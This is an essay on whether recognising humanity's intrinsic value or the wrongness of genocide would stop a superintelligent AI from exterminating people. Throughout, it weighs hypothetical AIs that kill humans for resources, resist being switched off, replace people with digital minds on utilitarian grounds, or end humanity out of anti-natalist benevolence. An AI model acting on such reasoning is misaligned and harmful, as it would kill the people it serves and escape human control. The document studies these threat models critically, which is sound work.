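# Would the Intrinsic Value of Humanity or the Wrongness of Genocide Restrain a Superintelligent AI?

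## The claim that morality would restrain a superintelligence

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not exterminate humanity, because it would recognize that human beings have intrinsic value or that exterminating them is wrong. This view is hardest to defend when applied to an AI that has the power to kill everyone and wants only something unrelated to people, such as paperclips.

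A stock example in the field is an AI whose one fundamental goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), along with AIs whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island or calculate the digits of pi. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. Such an AI could kill people without any ill will. In the version that the philosopher Leonard Dung recounts in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the AI turns all matter, including human bodies, into paperclips.

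### Goals, reasons and motives

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. It pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. Dung notes in a summary of his article that money is an instrumental goal, because people want it for what it buys. For the paperclip AI, factories, computing power and its own survival would be instrumental goals. The AI in question also starts with no humane desire, meaning no desire whose satisfaction would favour the survival or good of human beings. If it already wanted people to live, there would be little need for morality to restrain it.

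Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" makes such a machine conceivable. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goal would be easy to build. A superintelligence devoted to paperclips could therefore be possible but very unlikely.

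Bostrom also deliberately chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality". Some philosophers think that a fully rational agent could not care only about paperclips. Bostrom can grant them this, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever other faculty full rationality requires. So even if a truly rational machine would be good, a very capable one might not be, and humanity's survival depends on how the capable one behaves.

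Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. In *Against Coercion*, Maria Sekatskaya (2026) explains its appeal here by comparing morality to mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly reach the same result. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AIs would come to agree about them. She makes no stronger claim because it is still an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

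Moral realism by itself is a view about reasons, but humanity's fate would depend on the AI's motives. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and a motive is whatever in an agent's psychology inclines it to act. Agents often have a reason to act without a motive to do so. A man with a suspicious lump, for example, has a strong reason to see a doctor but may feel no inclination to go. Sekatskaya makes the same point about duty when she observes that agents can break moral laws but not physical ones, so recognising an obligation does not compel anyone to meet it. She nonetheless concludes that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values it had discovered. For that conclusion to hold, the AI would need a motive to follow those values, and recognising an obligation has not yet supplied one.

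### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for restraint looks like this:

1. There is a moral truth that humanity has intrinsic value (value in virtue of its own nature, and not through its effects or anyone's use for it) or that exterminating humanity is wrong.
2. That truth forbids what the AI would otherwise do.
3. The AI would know it.
4. Knowing it would motivate the AI, whatever the AI desired before.
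5. The motive would be strong enough to prevail over the AI's other motives.

If all five hold, the AI refrains. Each of them can fail while the ones before it stand.

Premise 1 is stronger than moral realism, since a realist could believe that no moral truth gives humanity special standing. Premise 2 can be false even if human beings have intrinsic value, because something of greater value could outweigh them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a powerful AI that accepts utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should bring about the greatest total well-being. Such an AI might conclude that people take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. An AI that instead treated every reasoning being as an end in itself would have a duty not to kill people, though it might not care whether they flourished.

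A superintelligence might also lack moral knowledge. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, but adds that a machine could be extremely intelligent without the faculty needed to grasp them. Premise 4 fails if the machine grasps the moral facts but is not motivated by them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. It works out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments many times over, and its likely response is "Yes, but so what". Premise 5 fails if an AI has some motivation not to kill but a much stronger desire to make paperclips. Bostrom notes that even if beliefs alone can sometimes motivate, sufficiently strong standing desires could lead an agent to take almost any course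 of action.

Other writers count the steps differently. Häggström has three: moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and whoever knows that truth acts on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", is sceptical of it, and asks separately whether objective morality would favour humanity's survival at all. His third step combines premises 4 and 5, which are worth separating because many philosophers who think that moral judgement always brings some motivation also think that other motives can override it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also says that the morality of intelligent agents depends on three premises, any or all of which might be true, but calls it "folly" to bet the future of humanity on all of them.

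### Who holds it and who denies it

Few people defend all five premises. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog comes close in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He argues that if moral realism is true, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its aims if it were really rational. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way but is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Most readers find this indifference irrational. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligence would find a life devoted to paperclips irrational in the same way.

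He concludes that the AI would do what is objectively good, and he accepts that this might not include keeping people alive. He doubts that a morally enlightened AI would kill everyone, but he writes that if killing everyone were objectively good, it ought to happen. So he defends premises 3 to 5 and leaves premise 2 open, because it depends on the moral facts. His position is coherent, but it offers much less reassurance to someone asking whether humanity would survive.

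The LessWrong post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* (2025) argues in six steps that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. Intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are moral truths, and moral beliefs constrain final goals. The crucial step is from beliefs to goals, and a footnote gives two arguments for it. The first is that an ideally rational agent who judges an act wrong has a decisive reason not to make that act its aim. The second is that a sufficiently rational agent who believes an act wrong gains a pro tanto motivation against it, meaning one that other motivations can outweigh. The first argument guarantees nothing about what a machine that is very intelligent but not ideally rational will want. The motivation in the second is of unknown strength and, according to the footnote, does not guarantee moral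 conduct even in a perfectly rational agent. One commenter objected that each step describes a tendency, possibly a weak one, and that a chain of tendencies does not make the conclusion likely.

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, another online essay, goes further and holds that a superintelligence would necessarily recognise objective value and preserve humanity because of it. In the academic literature, the philosophers Müller and Cannon make a related argument, which Häggström's paper sets out before answering it. They argue that ethical reasoning is an intellectual task, so a superintelligence must be far better at it than people are. People can already see that a world of paperclips is a poor goal, so there seems to be no reason why a superintelligence would not reflect on its own goals too.

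Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer, "Not in a sense that moves it to act". They dispute premise 4, and can do so while accepting that the machine would understand morality, perhaps very well. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might answer the question of what one ought to do better than anyone ever has, and not care about doing it.

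People nevertheless readily assume that intelligence brings goodness. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers and Jim Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, British participants read about an AI, or a man named Tom, whose intelligence had suddenly jumped. The researchers told them to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. Participants still came to see the agent as more concerned with avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, and the shift was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56). These results do not show whether people's expectations are correct, but they do suggest that the argument may sound more convincing than it is.

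### Two neighbouring claims

The argument from morality is about a machine that lacks humane desires, so it differs from the more common hope that AI will be kind because its makers trained it to be. Myers and Everett note that among present AI systems, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and point out that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that engineers build "maternal instincts" into AI, which Majid Rafizadeh describes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (2026), also relies on the makers, because it would give the machine a humane desire from the start. Rafizadeh himself wonders whether intelligence at its highest levels might favour kindness anyway, which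 is much closer to the argument from morality.

Bentham's Bulldog has defended both ideas at different times. He later estimated that misaligned AI has only a 2.6 per cent chance of causing extinction, a figure that *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* rejects. His estimate relies heavily on training and on better methods of alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he wants AIs to take over most high-stakes decisions, but only after strong evidence that they have no hidden schemes. He grants there that misaligned AIs would have "weird and unrecognizably alien values" and that giving one of them control of the world would be extremely bad. Neither the estimate nor the proposal depends on a misaligned AI becoming moral through reasoning.

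An AI might also spare people because they are useful to it or could harm it. In an example of Häggström's, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. The captor threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in sight unless it rewrites its own goal, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser obeys because that yields more paperclips. It ends up with a better goal but has learned nothing about ethics. The proposal Sekatskaya favours, a social contract between humans and AIs, also appeals to mutual advantage. Such a bargain protects people only while they have something to offer or to threaten with, unless the AI has by then come to value keeping it. If the wrongness of killing people restrained an AI at all, it would do so even when they were helpless.

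### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 0.65. She gives premise 2 a probability of 0.9 if premise 1 is true, and then, each time assuming that all the earlier premises hold, 0.8 to premise 3, 0.4 to premise 4 and 0.5 to premise 5. These numbers are purely illustrative. Her probability that the whole argument succeeds is

0.65 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09.

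She thinks it more likely than not that the moral truth exists, but puts the chance that it restrains the AI at about 0.09. If she became certain of premise 1 and changed nothing else, that chance would rise only to about 0.14. Someone can therefore be confident in moral realism and still doubt that morality would restrain the AI. Bentham's Bulldog's own estimates from 2023 also leave room for this doubt. He put moral realism at about 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis at about 50 per cent, which implies at least a 35 per cent chance that both are true.

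Two of the illustrative numbers resemble the results of a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates. The share of experts who accept a view is not the probability that it is true. Multiplying the two shares would also be a mistake because, as Dung remarks, moral realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism. Someone guided by the survey should therefore probably set premise 4, which assumes premise 1, below 0.41.

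Some writers on AI risk distrust this kind of multiplication. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy", and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* lists his three symptoms: people fail to update enough on the earlier stages when they judge the later ones, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they assign middling probabilities until the product is small. The warning applies here, because an AI that had understood and accepted a deep moral truth might be more reflective than the paperclip example suggests, and then 0.4 for premise 4 would be too low. There are also other routes to survival, such as training and bargaining, so 0.09 is not an estimate of humanity's chances. With these numbers, though, most of the doubt is about motivation. The first three premises together have a probability of about 0.47, and the two premises about motivation reduce this to 0.09.

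## What it means for humanity to have intrinsic value

The argument for restraint starts from the premise that humanity has intrinsic value or that exterminating it is wrong. The claim about value is ambiguous because "humanity" has several meanings. It may mean the roughly eight billion people now alive, each of them valuable. It may mean the species with its history, languages and arts, a single thing that outlasts its members. In Immanuel Kant's ethics, it means rational nature, the capacity to set ends for oneself and reason about how to pursue them.

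An AI could destroy some of these and leave others. If it killed everyone except 10,000 people, and they rebuilt the population, the species and rational nature would survive although nearly every individual had died. If it killed everyone but was itself a rational agent, rational nature would survive in the AI. The paper *'Humanity'* suggests that most people, when pressed, think of humanity more as a corporate entity independent of its parts, rather than equating it with all living humans. An AI that valued only the corporate entity could accept the deaths of most people without much regret.

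Some definitions are broader still. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On this definition, an AI that killed everyone and took our place would not have ended humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including non-biological ones.

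### Intrinsic value, final value and moral status

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) distinguishes two contrasts that other philosophers tended to conflate. Final value, which a thing has for its own sake, contrasts with instrumental value, which it has as a means. Intrinsic value contrasts with extrinsic value, which depends on a thing's relations to other things. Something can therefore have final value that is extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People may treasure it for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it.

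Some familiar reasons for valuing humanity resemble the reasons for valuing Lincoln's pen. Torres describes an "argument from cosmic significance", on which human extinction would be terrible because people may be the only moral agents the universe will ever contain. Being the only one of a kind is a relation to everything else, so this value could be final but not intrinsic. Humanity would also lose this value if anyone built a superintelligence that was itself a moral agent, since humans would no longer be the only ones.

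A being with moral status can be wronged, and others owe it something for its own sake. A painting may have final value, but burning it doesn't wrong the painting. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) similarly distinguishes things with final value that are themselves objects of ultimate concern, on whose behalf there are reasons to act, from those that only contribute value to something larger. If people matter only as contributions to the total value of the world, an AI that cared about value would care about that total.

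Kant's language can hide this difference. He wrote that rational beings have a dignity or intrinsic value "above all price", which sounds like a very large quantity of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against reading him that way, because if every rational being had infinite value, our world would already be the best of all possible worlds, which Kant denied. It interprets him as concerned with how we ought to behave toward rational beings, which is much closer to moral status.

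### A universe with and without people

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good. He used similar thought experiments to argue against the view that only pleasure is good. He found it absurd that a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love or beauty, could be better than one with all three and very slightly less pleasure.

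We can apply the test here by comparing a universe of only stars, gas and bare rock with one that also has a planet of people living reasonably happy lives. Most readers will think the second universe is better. If the people are in permanent dreamless sleep, most of the added value seems to disappear, so it apparently depends on conscious life and not on the presence of human bodies. If intelligent aliens with equally rich lives replace the people, hardly any of the value disappears. The test therefore gives much more support to the value of something people have than to the idea that being human is what matters.

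Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. Unless being a particular individual is itself a property that adds value, two universes are equally good if they differ only in which individuals live in them and those individuals have the same characters and histories. An AI guided only by this conception of intrinsic value would therefore have no reason to prefer the people now alive to equally good successors.

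Johann Frick locates the value in humanity itself. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which does not require more and more people, is that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with philosophers who think that humanity should be conserved, as other valuable existing things are. Samuel Scheffler, quoted by Torres, helps to explain why final value should favour survival. He thinks there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to persist.

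If Frick is right, an AI that responded properly to humanity's value would want humanity to continue. It is less clear how many people that would save, because Frick leaves open what counts as humanity's survival, and a lineage can continue through very few of its members.

Bernard Williams rejects the search for this kind of importance. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. He thinks people who look at the night sky and conclude that humanity is insignificant are confused, because they suppose we have failed a test that does not exist. We are important from our own point of view, which is "hardly surprising". Williams thinks "it's a human being" is a perfectly good reason for us to send help to a burning building. This reason does not depend on a further claim that intelligence or culture makes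 us better than other animals. If it did, he asks, why should we be the ones to flourish, when the diversification of insects is at least as spectacular?

Williams describes the ethical idea here as something like loyalty to one's species. In his example, benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters would be making an ethical appeal, but one addressed to fellow humans. An AI does not belong to the species, so this loyalty gives it no reason to spare anyone. If Williams is right about where our importance comes from, an AI could understand this loyalty completely without sharing it, as a foreigner can understand someone else's patriotism.

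Moral realists can reply that intrinsic value doesn't depend on the universe's approval. On one long-standing analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, a thing is intrinsically good if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. A realist can therefore accept that Williams argues effectively against a cosmic point of view and still think that any person or machine indifferent to human beings responds to them wrongly. But Williams still challenges the realist to explain why the fitting response for a human being should also be the fitting response for a paperclip maximiser.

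### The Superwisdom Thesis

*The Superwisdom Thesis* attempts that explanation. The inventor Max Abecassis wrote it in 2025 with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4. He begins with two geometric facts that any capable mind would discover. A sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area, and hexagonal cells divide up a flat area with the least wall. (He says hexagons save 15 per cent over squares, but for regular cells of equal area the saving is about 7 per cent.) Abecassis infers that some arrangements are objectively better than others. He proposes that a characteristic has objective value if it helps to generate, sustain or enhance complex systems whose parts achieve more together than they could separately. Turning the Earth's living things into uniform computing hardware would destroy this kind of complexity.

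Abecassis argues that human beings meet the criterion because they combine instinct with moderate intelligence, which makes them idealise, fall in love and long for transcendence. The same longing drives them to build minds greater than their own. A machine that improves itself must be able to tell better designs from worse ones, and Abecassis thinks this ability cannot be confined to engineering. The machine will also recognise good design in organisms, in people and in its own goals. He argues that it would be incoherent for the machine to recognise good design and keep a goal that destroys it, so the machine gives up the goal and preserves humanity. It would not simulate the Earth instead, because a perfect simulation would take more resources than the original.

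Things are always optimised for some purpose, and knowing how well something serves a purpose doesn't settle whether the purpose is worth serving. A sphere is an excellent shape for a storage tank but a poor one for a radiator, which needs a large surface to shed heat. The smallpox virus was highly optimised for spreading from person to person. One reader commented beneath the essay that both humans and AIs may well prize an elegant equation because it describes a complicated phenomenon simply, but that this makes elegance useful, not valuable in itself. Moore argued more generally that whatever natural property someone proposes as the definition of "good", one can still intelligibly ask whether things with that property are good. Philosophers dispute how much Moore's argument proves, but the radiator example is enough to show that being well optimised does not make something good.

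Abecassis could answer that his criterion concerns complexity, not optimisation in general. A parable by Nate Soares tests this answer. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of his book with Yudkowsky, a superintelligence burns every human being for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and they depend chaotically on the surroundings, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, yet they are worthless. Abecassis does say at one point that value belongs to what supports complex systems "capable of flourishing", which might exclude the puppets. But if flourishing means having a life that goes well, then the value comes from flourishing rather than complexity, and the AI still needs a reason to care whether lives go well.

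Even if the criterion is correct and the AI follows it, it is unclear how many people it would protect. Abecassis expects the AI to conclude that eight billion people are far too many for humans to live as their nature requires. He expects it to favour villages of 500 to 5,000 people, joined in networks of 25,000 to 100,000, along with some small self-sufficient nations. He writes that "population reduction will occur" and mentions demographic change, economic transformation and voluntary migration. He does not propose killing anyone, and he denies that the arrangement would amount to keeping people in a zoo. But he wants to preserve a pattern, the "quintessential human qualities", and that requires only enough people to keep the pattern going. If a single network of 100,000 people, one for every 80,000 alive today, preserved the pattern just as well as a larger population would, the criterion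 would provide no objection to the loss of everyone else.

A simpler proposal, which Elon Musk made in 2023, is that an AI intent on understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humanity is an interesting part of it. This gives people only instrumental value, as sources of knowledge, which protects them less than being valued for their own sake would. Their value to the AI falls as it learns. It might learn what it wanted from a few thousand captives, from recordings or from rough simulations, and it might find people most informative in experiments that they would hate. It could also decide that the matter we are made of would be more interesting if rearranged.

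### Promoting value and respecting it

One can respond to value by promoting it, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, or by respecting it, which means treating the things that have it in certain ways. Someone who promotes honesty would tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who respects honesty would refuse to lie. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* (2005) that philosophers have been too quick to assume that promoting or preferring is the only appropriate response. Admiration, love, respect, protection and cherishing, which are responses to a particular thing or person, can also be appropriate. An AI that only promotes the value people have may endanger the people themselves.

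Suppose that the matter and energy that now support 8 billion people could instead support 80 billion digital minds, conscious programs whose lives are each as good as a human life. Suppose also that people now alive have an average of 40 good years left and that the digital minds would run for 40 years. Killing everyone would then eliminate 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion good years, while the digital minds would gain 80 billion × 40 = 3,200 billion. Even if each victim suffered enough to cancel ten good years, the loss would grow by only 80 billion, and replacing humanity would still produce a net gain of 2,800 billion good years. Counting many future generations on both sides would leave the ratio of good years at ten to one.

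A total utilitarian should conclude that the AI ought to make the replacement if nothing better is available. The AI should also use any spare matter elsewhere, but the matter that people use would still do ten times as much good in the other form. Some estimates put the number of digital people that the reachable universe could support at 10<sup>58</sup> or more. Torres explains that on this view people are interchangeable "containers" of value. The total utilitarian still holds that human lives have intrinsic value, and counts each of the 8 billion people as fully as each of the 80 billion.

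Dan Hendrycks has this danger in mind when he warns in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* about an AI that discovers utilitarianism. He adds that a social contract might not help. The philosopher John Rawls asked what society people would choose if they did not know their place in it, and thought they would protect the worst off. AIs might leave humans out of the exercise, much as humans rarely imagine they could turn out to be cows. The economist John Harsanyi thought the choosers would pick the society with the highest average well-being. In the replacement case as described, the average is the same either way, so Harsanyi's rule would favour neither outcome. If the digital lives were even slightly better than human ones, it would favour replacement.

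One natural escape is to deny that creating happy beings makes the world better. Frick discusses this idea, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, along with John Broome's objection that such neutrality is "greedy". The objection is easiest to see in a comparison of three worlds:

- In world A the 8 billion people live out their lives and there are no digital minds.
- In world B the people live out their lives and there are also 80 billion digital minds whose lives are barely worth living.
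- In world C the people die early and the same 80 billion digital minds have excellent lives.

If adding minds is neutral, B is not worse than A. B and C contain the same individuals, and the digital minds gain far more in C than the people lose, so C is plausibly better than B. If it is, C cannot be worse than A, even though C involves the deaths of 8 billion people. If A were better than C, and C better than B, A would be better than B, which neutrality rules out. Someone who opposes the replacement must therefore reject one of these comparisons or appeal to something other than the ranking of outcomes.

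On a Kantian view, each person is an end in themselves, so nobody may use or destroy a person to produce more of what is valuable. Possible digital minds have no claim to exist that an AI could weigh against the claims of living people, so the AI may not kill people to create digital minds, whether it could create 80 billion or 80 trillion. This strong protection covers individuals, not the species. An AI that harmed nobody would have no obvious Kantian duty to keep humanity going after the last person had chosen not to have children. And if digital minds already existed and were rational agents, they would have the same standing as people, and the AI may not delete them to make room for us.

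*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) takes a position between these. It defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen gives three grounds for this bias, according to a review of his collected papers published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. First, a thing can have personal value because of its relationship to someone, as a house does for a family. Second, it can have particular value as the thing it is, beyond the amount of value in it. Third, we should accept some things as given rather than treat everything as material for improvement. An AI with no attachment to people would lack the grounds for valuing them personally, but it could still give weight to their particular value.

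According to the review, Cohen's bias is not absolute, so a large enough replacement could outweigh it. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a conservative gives existing lives three times the weight of possible new ones. The 8 billion existing people then count as 24 billion, which is still fewer than 80 billion replacements. The weight would have to exceed ten to protect people in this case, and a more efficient way of running digital minds would raise the required weight again. Treating the bias as a multiplier therefore offers little safety against a superintelligence, which could keep finding better replacements.

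In *Against Conservatism About Value*, Bentham's Bulldog rejects the bias itself, arguing that people's well-documented preference for the status quo would give them conservative intuitions even if conservatism were false. He also asks whether the loss of a replaced thing is supposed to be bad only at the moment of replacement or for as long as the original would have lasted. In the case of the digital minds, a loss that is bad only at one moment looks small beside centuries of greater value. If the loss is bad for as long as the original would have lasted, the badness ends within about a century for each person now alive, but it could continue for a very long time for humanity as a whole. The conservative therefore does better to value the species than to value its members individually, although valuing the species alone would permit an AI to keep only a remnant.

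### Those who accept replacement

Some people would accept a version of this exchange. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. We may be able to do this by creating artificial beings with better lives than ours and leaving them the planet's resources. If so, he concludes, we should engineer our own extinction. His argument depends on the sacrifice being small. Dying out by having no more children might meet that condition, but a massacre would not.

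Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), went further in remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote. He asked his listeners whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He thinks it "kind of arrogant" to suppose that the human form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote a *New York Times* account of a conversation in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

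Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity will one day build or meet minds very unlike its own, and they say they care about the welfare of such minds. But they compare killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision to the behaviour of a supervillain. They also doubt that the successors would be worth having, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. This is a good answer to anyone who would welcome whatever AI comes next, but it does not settle the case of the 80 billion minds, which are stipulated to be conscious and to have good lives.

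The case is awkward for anyone who relies on moral truth for protection, because it suggests that an AI that cared about objective value, and was right about it, might be a threat just as a paperclip maximiser would be. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, suggests that even superintelligences successfully designed to be friendly might one day work out the correct values and find that "we do not matter at all". People would then be worse off than if the machines had never reconsidered their goals.

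### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In his 2017 essay *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a wholly benevolent superintelligence that understands human minds better than humans do and has no wish to replace humanity with anything. It observes that people care greatly about avoiding suffering, and that conscious creatures produced by evolution almost never have lives in which the good outweighs the bad. People fail to see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", an attachment to life that does not depend on how good life is. The machine also reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and decides to act on this. Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking about our own values, not as a prediction.

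Williams had already described something very similar. Some utilitarians ask us to guide our conduct by the outlook of an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. If anyone did so for a moment, Williams wrote, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". He took this as a reason to reject the ideal observer. Human sympathy makes sense as part of a human life, he thought, and nobody could step outside that life and feel everything at once to learn how to act better. His reply is persuasive about people, who would go mad if they took in all that suffering, but less persuasive about a machine, which might not.

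Critics can also dispute the machine's premises. Most people say they are glad to be alive, and Metzinger's machine has to treat nearly all of them as mistaken about their lives. Perhaps they are, but a bias in favour of existence would only explain why people might overrate their lives. It would not show how bad those lives are. The machine also gives suffering far more weight than joy, and many moral theories do not.

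Toby Handfield reaches a related conclusion without any such machine. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these will eventually favour hastening the species' end. On his account, our descendants would face a painful conflict between the two kinds of reason. An AI with no attachments to people would not, since only the impartial reasons would apply to it.

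Even so, judging that human existence is not worth continuing does not by itself permit anyone to end it by force. Torres reports that most philosophers who think extinction would be an improvement also think it would be wrong to cause it through suffering, early death or violations of people's autonomy. David Benatar, for example, believes that coming into existence is always a harm, but he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. An AI that agreed with him on both points would have to rely on argument. Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone not to have children, so the species dies out over about 120 years.

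## What makes genocide wrong, and what that forbids an AI

An AI might refrain from killing people because killing them is wrong, whatever it thinks their lives are worth. It could kill every human being without clearly meeting the precise legal definition of genocide, even though genocide is the natural name for that wrong.

### The crime in the Genocide Convention

Raphael Lemkin, a lawyer and refugee from Poland, introduced the word in 1944 to describe Nazi Germany's destruction of whole peoples. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) made it a crime that states undertake to prevent and punish. Article II lists five kinds of act, which count as genocide if someone does them in order to destroy all or part of a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such":

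- (a) killing the group's members
- (b) doing them serious bodily or mental harm
- (c) deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions calculated to destroy it physically
- (d) imposing measures meant to prevent births in the group
- (e) taking its children by force and giving them to another group.

Article IV of the Genocide Convention provides for punishing rulers, officials and private individuals, but not machines. An AI's act could still fit the definition of genocide even if no court could punish the AI.

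Humanity as a whole is not one of the groups listed in the Genocide Convention. An AI that killed everyone would kill every Icelander and every Sikh, and so would destroy all the listed groups, but the Convention also requires an intent to destroy a group "as such". Lemkin (1947), in *Genocide as a Crime under International Law*, explained that the perpetrators of genocide select individuals for destruction only because they belong to the group. An AI that killed everyone would not be selecting its victims.

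The list could easily have been longer. In 1933 Lemkin proposed a crime of exterminating "racial, religious or social collectivities". A 1946 UN General Assembly resolution condemned genocide on "religious, racial, political or any other grounds", which seems broad enough to cover killing people for being human. The 1948 list is what states could agree on, so its omission of humanity is no evidence that exterminating everyone would be a lesser wrong.

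Genocide's intent requirement is a second obstacle. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time, ruling nine to six that Myanmar had committed it against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a summary by the law firm Aceris Law, explains that the court looked for both intentional killing and the specific intent to destroy the group. A killing is intentional if the killer means to cause death or knows that death is a likely consequence. An AI that stripped the Earth's surface for raw materials, knowing that everyone would die, would meet the standard for intentional killing but not obviously for genocide.

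Lawyers disagree about whether the specific intent requires purpose or only knowledge, as Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*. Claudia Card (2003) describes the same disagreement among philosophers and historians in *Genocide and Social Death*. Hugo Adam Bedau argued that the United States did not commit genocide in Vietnam, because it did not aim to destroy the Vietnamese people, even if their destruction was likely and foreseeable. Israel Charny, by contrast, thinks the Stalin grain policy that caused a famine in the 1930s was genocidal. Stalin may have wanted only grain to trade for industrial materials, but he foresaw that millions would die. A paperclip maximiser resembles Stalin on this description, because it wants materials and knows that taking them will kill people.

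A perpetrator can also have several aims at once. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective, but that a court may infer it from conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents. The majority found that this did not account for the evidence as a whole, while the six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other explanations. The paperclip maximiser's demand for materials would be an excellent alternative explanation, because it would account for all of the machine's conduct. If the machine killed people to stop them from switching it off, it would intend their deaths as a means, though still not because of their nationality, race or religion.

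"Omnicide", the killing of every human being, is a more fitting word than "genocide". The Los Angeles Times' *Octogenarian Coined ‘Omnicide’ During Lifelong Push for Peace* credits the word to the philosopher John Somerville, who was writing about nuclear war. But Torres points out that under the broader definitions of humanity, a superintelligence's killing of all *Homo sapiens* could be more like genocide than omnicide.

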